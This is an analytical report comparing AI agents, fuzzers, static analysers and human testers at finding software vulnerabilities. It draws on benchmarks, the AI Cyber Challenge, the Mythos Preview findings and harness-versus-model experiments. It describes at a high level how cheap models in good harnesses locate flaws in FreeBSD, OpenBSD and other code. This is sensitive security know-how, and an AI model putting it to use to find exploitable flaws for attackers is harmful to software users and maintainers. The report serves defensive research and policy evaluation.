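*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison on whole programs. It first appeared in January 2026, and the researchers later extended it to newer models. They gathered 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs and tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6), along with four conventional analysers and five research systems built around language models. Every tool searched only for the types of flaw under study, and the agents had no internet access. The researchers then ran the tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, where nobody knew in advance which vulnerabilities existed.

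| Tool | Known flaws found | Precision on known flaws | False reports in current projects | Average time per project | Average model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 (72%) | 31% | 103 of 131 (79%) | 13 minutes | $9.67 |
| Codex | 165 of 265 (62%) | 46% | 9 of 44 (20%) | 15 minutes | $5.38 |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 3% | 704 of 829 checked (85%) | 21 minutes | None |
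| SpotBugs (Java only) | 23 of 155 (15%) | 2% | 544 of 631 checked (86%) | 3 minutes | None |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 (3%) | 0.3% | 345 of 369 checked (93%) | Under 1 minute | None |

The agents found far more of the known flaws than the analysers did, with fewer false alarms. The flaws were all public, so the agents' models may have memorised some of them in training. The precision figures can also understate every tool's precision, because they count any report that doesn't match a known flaw as false.

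Codex also judged the reports for the current projects, including its own. People checked 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five real and five false reports for each tool in each repository, which probably covered most of Codex's 44 reports. This check makes Codex's low rate of false reports more believable, although 44 is a small number.

Much of the analysers' trouble came from failing to recognise each project's own functions. A memory leak, for example, occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it. Analysers recognise the standard functions for reserving and releasing memory, but large projects often write their own. When Li and colleagues gave the tools a list of these functions, CodeQL's recall on memory leaks rose from 6% to 56%, Codex's from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. An analyser that a project's engineers have configured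 carefully can therefore do much better than the table suggests. Even so, CodeQL found fewer leaks with the list than either agent found without it.

Reviewing false alarms can take longer than running the scan. Two of the researchers spent over 150 hours examining 355 warnings and working out what had gone wrong, about 25 minutes per warning. At that rate, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to review the 6,345 warnings that CodeQL gave for one multimedia project. In practice it would take much less time, because 4,827 of those warnings had the same cause, and an engineer who understood it could dismiss them together. The project has functions that never return an empty result when used as intended, and CodeQL flagged nearly every place where the code didn't check for one.

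Adding a language model to a fixed procedure did not reliably help. Two of the research systems handled C and C++, and even with GPT-5.4 they found only 2 of the 110 flaws in those languages. One of them cost an average of $173 per project with its original model. The general agents found far more, which Li and colleagues suggest was partly because the agents could explore the code freely. The agents still tended to miss flaws in very long files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents missed the function that reserved the memory.

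### Access-control flaws

Fuzzers and general-purpose analysers are not well suited to finding access-control flaws. Suppose a customer of an online shop can see another customer's invoice by changing the invoice number in a request. Nothing crashes, and code that fetches an invoice by number is normal. The program fails to check that the invoice belongs to the person asking, and each program does that check in its own way.

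Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tests how well models find this type of flaw in four programs. People reviewed 275 possible flaws and judged 144 of them real. Mythos found 20 of the 144, a recall of 13.9%, with a precision of 80%. It ranked fifth of 17 configurations on precision but fifteenth on recall. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, 38.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision, 88.9%, but a recall of only 6.7%.

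Semgrep calls all 17 configurations "raw", but Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. The other models were given a prompt without such a product. Mythos's reports were matched to real flaws by a language model, and the other models' reports by fixed rules. Semgrep also sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing that a famous model is not enough on its own.

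The published numbers also suggest that Semgrep scored the models against different lists. It ranks the open-weight model GLM 5.2 above Mythos, with a recall of 16%. But GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw, which implies that it found about 19 flaws, one fewer than Mythos. Nineteen is 16% of about 119 rather than 144. Mythos's exact rank therefore means little, though it would be far behind Opus 5 on either list. The benchmark is better evidence that all of these models, used this way, miss most access-control flaws. It didn't test a conventional analyser on its own, so it can't show whether one would miss more.

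### Letting ordinary analysis narrow the search

*OpenAnt*, a free tool from the security company Knostic, uses conventional analysis to decide which code a language model should read. Korda and Evron (2026) ran it on eight open-source projects with 64,132 functions. The conventional analysis first discarded every function that outside input did not seem able to reach, leaving 2,281. The model then picked out 586 that seemed exposed to attack and flagged 376 of those as possibly vulnerable. When the model had to work out how a remote attacker could use each flaw, 190 remained. Finally, the system wrote and ran its own tests, which reproduced 144.

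The whole search cost $1,461, or about $10 per reproduced flaw. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the first step. The cost per flaw varied widely between projects. Two tools for building automated workflows accounted for 147 of the 190 findings, while searching the encryption library OpenSSL cost $443 and yielded one reproduced flaw.

These figures come from the tool's makers, who did not run fuzzers or other analysers on the same projects. Claude models reported the flaws and wrote the tests, so the same misunderstanding could affect a report and its test. The 144 successes don't measure recall, and the first step discards any vulnerable function it wrongly classifies as unreachable.

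### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest, gives the best evidence of what models add to fuzzing. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching real open-source programs for planted flaws and trying to fix them. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. The 86% includes every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found. The increase isn't purely technical progress, because the final used different programs and flaws and gave the teams more freedom in how to run their systems. By DARPA's count at the time, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

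Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tested how many of the planted flaws an ordinary fuzzer could find. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They ran many copies of the fuzzer in parallel for up to six hours, repeated this three times, and counted a flaw if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. Combining their counts with DARPA's total gives the following overlap.

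| | Fuzzer alone found it | Fuzzer alone missed it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one team found it | 32 | 22 |
| No team found it | 2 | 7 |

A plain fuzzer could have found more than half of the flaws that the teams found. The organisers had made some flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repairs. The fuzzer also had the advantage of running only on the parts of each program that contained a flaw, while the teams' systems had to search all of the code.

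Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 extra flaws to the language models. Nearly all the teams already ran fuzzers in parallel, and only a few had improved them in other ways. One team used only parallel fuzzing and language models, and still found several flaws that the fuzzer alone missed. This is good indirect evidence, but nobody reran the systems with the models switched off.

The models were most useful where an input had to satisfy a condition that random changes seldom meet, such as being a valid spreadsheet or having the right encoding. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information about which recent code change to examine, and this narrowed the search considerably. The models did badly when they had to encrypt data themselves, because they made mistakes in the long calculations.

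In most of the systems, models and fuzzers used each other's output. A model read the code and wrote starting files, which the fuzzer altered to explore the code further. If a model's attempt to trigger a flaw failed, the fuzzer could start from that attempt. The model also used the fuzzer's record of which code had run to see where the inputs were getting stuck.

Teams with different methods scored well in the contest. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and used models only for supporting jobs, yet it earned 70 points for demonstrating flaws, second to the winner's 80. Theori, which gave its models the most independence, earned the most points for demonstrating flaws in Java programs. Reliability affected the scores as much as method did, and two of the leading systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only the basic techniques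 would have finished in the top three.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task and contrasts this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the second-placed team, Trail of Bits, defines a task as any successful submission, including a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's report, so the same flaw could count many times. The teams together spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted or real, though the money also paid for repairs. Computing, much of it for fuzzing, cost over three times as much as the models.

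### Comparison with people

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* compares Mythos Preview's findings in Firefox with those of human experts. Mozilla's developers, who have studied the reports of the world's best security researchers for years, write that the model is "every bit as capable" as those researchers. They had found no type or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't, and they had not seen the model find anything that an elite researcher couldn't have found.

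Mozilla's opinion deserves weight because it knows its own code and had to fix the flaws. But it was working with Anthropic at the time, and it did not give people and the model the same task. The flaws a model found also reveal little about the ones it missed.

If Mozilla is right that people could have found all the same flaws with enough time, the model's main advantage is that it can read more code. The FFmpeg flaw fits this explanation. Seeing that one number has two meanings doesn't take exceptional skill, but somebody has to read that part of the code with the question in mind. Mozilla expects this to help defenders in the long run, because when searches take little expert time, an attacker who can devote months of it to a single flaw has less of an advantage.

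Klarich (2026), product chief of Palo Alto Networks, one of the Glasswing partners, wrote in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that the newest models had done the equivalent of a full year of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Klarich did not explain how the company measured a year's effort or how many testers it assumed. Hundreds of the company's engineers helped assess the models. The same post advertises a new paid service for protecting customers from AI-assisted attacks.

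A month later, Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) gave more detailed figures, reporting that the company had scanned more than 130 products in about a month and found 75 real vulnerabilities. The company usually finds and discloses five to ten a month, or 60 to 120 a year, so 75 is roughly a normal year's total. The earlier claim is therefore plausible as a description of output. But the comparison is between an unusually large effort and ordinary months, and a first search with a new tool finds flaws that have built up over many years.

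About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms. If that rate applies to the whole search, people had to check about 107 reports to find the 75 real flaws. Axios quotes Klarich saying that the models "aren't magic" and that the company spent a great deal of time building a harness for them. An ordinary testing team with the same staff, time and management attention would presumably also have found more flaws than usual.

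### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be ranked directly. They show where each method is strong, but there are few measurements of human testers.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | Computing time, plus the work of connecting the fuzzer to the program | 34 of 63 planted flaws (Zhang and colleagues); mainly flaws that cause crashes | Runs differ, but anyone can rerun a crashing input | Rare, though many crashes are harmless |
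| Static analysers | Usually minutes of computing per project, plus time to configure rules and check warnings | 3–15% of known flaws for the three in the table above (Li and colleagues) | The same code and rules give the same warnings | 85–93% of the reports checked (Li and colleagues) |
| Language-model agents | $5–10 for a short scan (Li and colleagues); just under $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | 62–72% of known flaws (Li and colleagues), but far fewer in Semgrep's access-control test | Answers can change from run to run, as o4-mini's did on the OWASP program | 20–79% in current projects (Li and colleagues); about 30% at Palo Alto Networks |
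| Human testers | Specialist wages | Any type of flaw, but only in the code they have time to read | Varies with the person and how tired they are | No comparable figure |

### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a test in which fuzzers, analysers, models and people search the same untouched code with equal budgets. In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that existing scores can't replace such a test, because two results are directly comparable only if the code, available information, tools, checks, budget and human help are the same, or if someone has accounted for the differences.

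A fair comparison would need code that no method has already searched, because whichever method goes first finds the easy flaws. Fuzzers went first on FFmpeg, so a model could find only what they had left. If a model had gone first, a later fuzzer might have looked just as impressive for finding what the model missed. The best test would use a finished program that its owner has never published or tested for security, since no model could have read about its flaws.

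A budget for comparing these methods would have to cover wages as well as computing. If a specialist costs $200 an hour, $20,000 would pay for either 100 hours of expert code reading or a search like Anthropic's of OpenBSD, with nothing left to pay someone to check the results. The fuzzing team would need to pay someone to connect the fuzzer to the program, and the analyser team would need to pay someone to configure the analyser to recognise the project's own functions. Engineers who know the program would then judge every report without knowing which method had produced it.

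Such a test could also give a rough idea of how many flaws all the methods had missed. Suppose one method finds 40 real flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second method has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. Together the two methods have found 58, so about 42 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. With software the estimate would probably be too low, because flaws that are easy for one method to find are often easy for the other too.

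## How much is due to the model and how much to the system around it

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview on the assumption that attackers could not easily get similar results without it. If the harness (the software around the model) matters more than the model, an attacker could put a cheap public model in a good harness and find much the same flaws. By May 2026 some commentators thought that tests had settled the question. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model and called that model "just as good", though it needed more scaffolding.

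Building and running a harness takes skill, so cheap models would not enable everyone to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, who calls a model "a brain without a body" and says it works best with a skilled person in control. Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers would have less to learn than defenders, because they already know how attacks work.

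### AISLE's division of the work

AISLE, the start-up that competes with Anthropic, has made the strongest case for the harness. Its founder, Fort, divides the work into four jobs. Scanning means going through a large program and choosing which functions to examine. Detection means seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code. Triage and repair come after that. (He lists building exploits as a possible fifth job, and concedes that it may need a stronger model.)

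Fort argues that cheap models are already good enough at detection for a company to run them on all of its code, instead of paying for an expensive model to guess where to look. This makes scanning easier but triage harder, because every extra function examined could produce a false alarm.

### Eight models and two famous flaws

In April 2026, days after the Mythos announcement, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code behind two of Anthropic's best-known findings. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing server, which copied data from a network message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fit. Each model received only the faulty function and some background, including that the length of the data came from the network. The models could not use tools or run code.

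All eight models detected the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (the pieces of text that companies bill by).

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Explaining it requires recognizing that comparisons between numbers very far apart can give contradictory results, then working out how that affects the rest of the function. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and Kimi K2 explained part of it. The other six did worse, and Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

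Both tests left out scanning, since somebody had already found the right function. The essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* compares the difference between these tests and a real search to that between telling one person which paragraph contains a misspelt adjective and asking another to proofread a 1,000-page book. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve unaided, but replies that a good harness would give them small pieces of code anyway. His reply is fair about the size of the pieces but weaker about the hints, because the OpenBSD test pointed the models towards the kind of arithmetic that goes wrong, and a harness searching new code would have no basis for choosing that hint.

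### The same function after the fix

A reader named Chase Brower then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six models, running each three times on the faulty function and three times on the repaired one.

| Model | Faulty version: found the flaw | Fixed version: called it safe |
|---|---|---|
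| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The models that failed usually argued that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, but the length is stored in a variable that cannot hold a negative number.

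The last three models in the table answered "vulnerable" in all six of their runs. They described the real flaw correctly in the faulty version, so they were not just guessing. But a maintainer could learn nothing from their verdict alone, and in a real program, where safe functions vastly outnumber vulnerable ones, most of their reports would be false. Fort takes the result as further evidence for his view, since something other than the model has to remove these errors. The result also weakens the simplest interpretation of his first test, that a cheap model can do what Mythos does.

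### Whole files instead of functions

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the same two flaws without hints in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, running each model eight times per flaw. The five included the three leading models on public sale, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 80 runs gave a fully correct answer.

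Some models came closer than Semgrep's scoring suggests. Opus 4.6 named the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming something else. Semgrep gave little credit unless the known flaw was the main finding, although in a real search a flaw listed second would still count as found.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. All three leading models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run. The OpenBSD flaw has three parts, and Opus 4.6 identified at least two of them in all eight runs and all three in one run. Gemini missed the flaw every time. DeepSeek R1 described the whole flaw correctly in one run but then concluded that the code was safe.

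Eight runs are too few to show that a model can't find something. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, and the agents could run the program to test their guesses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have failed under Anthropic's conditions.

### Why the results seem to conflict

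Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results from whole files. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each in a free coding agent. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a certificate flaw in the encryption library Botan every time. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the FFmpeg flaw or the certificate flaw in wolfSSL. The closest run on wolfSSL noticed where a check was missing but misunderstood what the check was for.

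Most of the difference from Semgrep's results comes from how Vidoc's harness divided the work, which an appendix describes. The harness first had the model divide the file into pieces, then started a separate agent on each piece. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, one of which was the faulty function. So although Vidoc started with a whole file, the agent that found the flaw looked at a single function, much as in the easier tests.

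| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with background and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully, 1 partly |
| Semgrep, functions | The faulty function | All 8 runs for each of the 3 leading models | Fully correct in 3 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep, files | The whole file | Fully correct in 0 of 40 runs | Fully correct in 0 of 40 runs |
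| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the harness split into pieces | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all with Opus 4.6 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of its eight runs on the OpenBSD file in one company's tests and in all three in the other's. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the harness, the instructions or the scoring. GPT-5.4 failed all three of its runs with the same Vidoc harness that Opus 4.6 used, so the model matters too, at least for the harder flaw.

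Vidoc, which sells a service for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, doesn't report what the agents on the other 41 pieces of the FreeBSD file found. If ten of them raised false alarms, somebody would have had to check eleven reports to find the real flaw. All of these tests also began with a file that people already knew to be vulnerable, whereas a search of the whole FreeBSD kernel would have to cover about 35,000 files.

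### Cheap models on a whole kernel

In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to answer the objection about hand-picked code by building a simple scanner that has a cheap model read every file separately and then recheck its own findings several times. He tested it with six models on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the fixed version. GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed all three of its earlier runs on the fixed function, passed all three this time. But rechecking probably also makes models miss some real flaws. Qwen3 32B found the flaw in only one of three runs, after finding it in all three when it saw the function alone.

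He then ran the scanner on the entire kernel, 7.5 million lines of code, using GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model OpenAI offered. The experiments cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and the company reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. It reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team was still investigating a 26-year-old memory flaw when the post appeared.

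Here a very cheap model did discover real vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that scanning doesn't require a model like Mythos. But hundreds of findings went unreviewed, so the scanner's precision is unknown. Fort does not report that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. He also tried it on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full commercial system had found, and it reliably detected only a handful.

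In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar measured some of the missing precision by running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. The first run, with Google's Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the famous flaw. Gemma found that flaw in all 17 further runs on the vulnerable file, so the first failure was bad luck. False alarms were a more lasting problem. The researcher added a check that made the same model work out whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This check cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the famous flaw when given that report separately. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems, but has published the results for others to check.

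### New flaws with older models

Rediscovering a published flaw is less convincing than finding a new one. In August 2026 the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, published an account by Niels Provos, the security specialist who added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw in 1998.

Provos built a free harness in which one agent directs the others and keeps a written record of what they have tried. In its first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an old mistake of his by reading the code but could not demonstrate it. Provos then manually guided Opus 4.6 through a demonstration. The guided demonstration proves little about unaided search, because Provos knew where the flaw was.

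Provos's later results are better evidence. After he improved the harness, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that people had fuzzed and reviewed for years. Opus 4.6 found one in a media program, though he had to help with the final confirmation. For another project he switched to the open-weight model GLM 5.1 without changing the harness, and it found an 18-year-old memory flaw.

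A search cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens but cost about as much as Sonnet. A smaller model that Provos tried could not operate the harness. He concludes that a model must meet a minimum level of quality, and that the best open-weight models now exceed it. He withheld the names of the projects while their maintainers prepared fixes, and he does not say how many searches found nothing.

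### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to separate the model's effect from the harness's is to keep one fixed and change the other. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) partly did this in October, in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They searched about 150 files of a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public, using 24 combinations of model and agent software, and ran each combination twice. Other models then reviewed the findings, and tests confirmed them.

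The choice of model made a large difference. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 confirmed security flaws per run, GPT-5.5 found 86.5, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 11.5. Price was a poor guide to results. GLM-5.3-Flash found 93.5 flaws per run at about $0.05 each, compared with $1.25 each for GPT-5.5. The models were also paired with different agent software, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the models.

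In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde kept each model in its own agent software and changed the help it received. They compared a short, plain instruction with detailed guidance plus a map of how the program's functions call one another.

| Model | Flaws per run, plain instruction | Flaws per run, guidance and map | Change in score weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 25.5 | +86% |
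| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 42.0 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | +2% |

The extra help nearly doubled the number of flaws the small model found but barely changed the strongest model's results. A good harness can therefore partly make up for a weak model. GPT-5.5 found about six times as many flaws as Gemma when both had the plain instruction, and still found three times as many when both had the extra help. Composer-2.5, a cheap model from the coding company Cursor, overtook GPT-5.5.

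The map was less useful than it appears from the table. GLM-5.1 found 71.5 flaws per run with the guidance alone, so adding the map made its results worse, as it did for Composer-2.5 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1's guidance-only runs also cost five times as much as its plain ones, so part of the gain from guidance may come from a longer search. Each setting had only two runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

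Other kinds of help benefit strong models more. In June, Nohl's *Beyond Fable* compared giving a model one large review task with splitting it into steps. Splitting raised the number of findings from 22 to 43 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 28 to 54 for GLM-5, but only from 12 to 17 for a small Gemma model. Nobody checked all of these findings, so some of the increase may be false alarms. Strong models may gain little from a map of the code, which they could draw themselves, but gain much from instructions that stop them from finishing early.

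Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses on its access-control test, and the highest recall was 6.5 times the lowest. Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model, but the models it tested without a special harness differed almost as much, by a factor of 5.7. One of the three harnesses was Semgrep's own product.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 specialised agents, which Microsoft was testing with customers. It states that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". Using only publicly available models, the system scored 88.45% on CyberGym, about five points above the next entry on the benchmark's public ranking. Microsoft doesn't report what the same models score in a simple harness, so it is unclear how much the agents added to the score.

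Mozilla built its system for searching Firefox around Opus 4.6, which found many serious flaws, and then switched to Mythos Preview while keeping the harness. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a better model improves every stage, from spotting possible flaws to demonstrating and explaining them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about 300 of them found with Mythos, compared with 60 to 70 in each of the two previous months. It credits both the model and its own improvements to the harness. It doesn't say how much searching each model did, so the increase can't be divided between the model and the harness.

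These results suggest that the harness largely determines which code the model examines and how many false alarms reach people, while the model limits how subtle a flaw the search can detect. Withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop attackers from finding flaws like the FreeBSD one. It may have delayed the discovery of subtler flaws, though Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, found the OpenBSD flaw once a harness had directed it to the right file.

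### Three models, almost no flaws in common

Models can also find similar numbers of flaws without finding the same ones. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that in November the software supply-chain security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects, using the same harness and checks for each model. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct issues remained.

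Of the 121 findings, only one came from all three models, while 20 came from two and 100 from just one. Mythos had the most findings that passed the checks, but it did not lead on every project. Its search cost about $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two missed, though it was the worst at judging what an attacker could exploit.

The low overlap between the models' results suggests that many flaws remain. The three models made 143 finds, or about 48 each, counting an issue once for each model that found it. Any two models shared about 8 finds on average, or about a sixth of each model's total. Capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate fish populations, would therefore give a total of about 300 issues, with about 175 still undiscovered. One issue appeared in all three sets of results, which is about the number expected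 under the same assumptions.

The estimate could be too high or too low. False alarms that passed Echo's checks would mostly appear in a single model's results, which would inflate the total. Specialisation would also inflate it. If one model looked mainly for memory flaws and another for logic flaws, their results would overlap very little even if each had found nearly everything of its kind. Flaws that are easy for every model to find push the estimate down.

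Chance explains some of the difference between models, because even the same model finds different flaws from run to run. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, between 35% and 83% of the flaws that a model found across two runs appeared in both. In Echo's test, the equivalent figure for pairs of models was about 9%. The programs were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models differ by more than chance in which flaws they find.

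Searching more times and with more models misses fewer flaws, but still misses some. The 24 combinations in the October study found 265 security flaws in total, and only 14% of these came from a single model. The best combination found just 60% of the 265 in its two runs. The study also confirmed 65 defects, including both ordinary bugs and security flaws, that none of the 48 runs had reported.

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort points out that his company, AISLE, found three vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched it, bringing the public count to three for each company. He presents this as proof that AISLE matches Mythos at finding zero-days. The tie is weak evidence of equal ability, because public counts also depend on how long each company searched and how much it has yet to disclose. AISLE's later finds more strongly support the conclusion that a search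 with Mythos leaves flaws for others to find.

When a restricted model and a cheap one find mostly different flaws, attackers without the restricted model will miss some of the flaws it would have found, which strengthens the case for restricting it. But defenders who search only with the restricted model will miss flaws that attackers can find with the cheap one, which weakens the case.

### The experiment that would decide it

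A decisive test would run every model in every harness. The models could be a restricted one such as Mythos, last year's best public model and a cheap open-weight one. The harnesses could be a plain request to search the program, a simple scanner that goes through it file by file, and the best commercial system available. Running each of the nine combinations ten times would be enough to distinguish large differences from luck.

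As in a fair comparison with fuzzers and people, the test would need equal budgets, an unpublished program and judges who don't know which combination produced each report. With equal budgets, a cheap model could search many times for the price of one search by an expensive model. Microsoft has used a small target of this kind, an unpublished Windows driver with 21 planted flaws that it gives to job applicants. Its system found all 21 without a false alarm, so the driver is too easy to distinguish good systems from better ones. A larger program with real flaws would work better. After the first round, the testers should fix the confirmed flaws and run all nine combinations again to see which still report them.

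The most useful comparison for deciding whether to restrict access to Mythos would be to run it and the cheap model in the same harness, using the best one available. Access is less of an obstacle to this than it was in August, since Echo has now run a Mythos model in its own harness. If the cheap model found nearly all the serious flaws that Mythos found, with a similar number of false alarms, restricting Mythos would do little to keep those flaws from attackers. If Mythos found many more, the restriction would give defenders time to fix them until another company released a model as good.

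## Whether ability jumped or rose steadily

How much time defenders gain from a restriction on Mythos depends on how far ahead of other models it was. If models had been improving steadily, rivals were already close behind, and anyone watching the trend could have prepared. A sudden jump would have been harder to foresee. The published evidence points to fast progress throughout 2025 and early 2026, with a clear jump in April 2026 in building exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws.

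### Demonstrations from 2023 to 2025

Much cheaper models now do better than the early ones described here. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, reported that security specialists who tested the model found it could explain some vulnerabilities in source code, as long as the code was short enough for it to read in one go. It was poor at building exploits, and the card rated it below existing tools for finding new vulnerabilities. According to Irregular, the security community watched the models of this period with "a mix of curiosity and skepticism" because they often raised false alarms and could take in too little code at a time.

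Google's Project Zero suspected that poor test conditions explained some of the weak results. In June 2024 it presented Naptime, a harness that gave a model the tools a human researcher would use, such as a debugger. On one public set of small flawed programs, the best score for buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100%. Much of that gain came from the tools and the number of attempts, so the two scores alone overstate how much the models had improved.

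Naptime grew into Big Sleep, which found the SQLite flaw in autumn 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached a release. Google called the discovery the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. But the agent had started from a recent change to the code, and the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably have done at least as well. About a year later, Irregular counted more than 70 vulnerabilities on Big Sleep's public list.

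In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested how often OpenAI's o3 would find a flaw he had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. When he gave it the relevant code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and raised 28 false alarms. In most of the other runs it reported nothing. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another of its reports described a serious flaw that nobody had known about.

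Irregular puts the ratio of real flaws to noise in Heelan's work at about 1 to 50 and adds, "Noisy, but it worked." Few maintainers would have wanted raw output with that much noise. Heelan used no agent and no tools, so the result showed what the model could do just by reading the code.

### Three turning points in six months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), based on information from the company, reported that the model had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Axios called this an "inflection point" for defenders. Two months later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, and Carlini and colleagues called the moment a "watershed". Irregular had already written in late 2025 that the decisive change had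 come that year.

The counts of 500 and "thousands" can't measure how much the model improved, because Anthropic did not publish the size of the two searches. The three competing dates are more informative. They are what one would expect if ability was rising quickly all along and each observer noticed it when it became useful to them.

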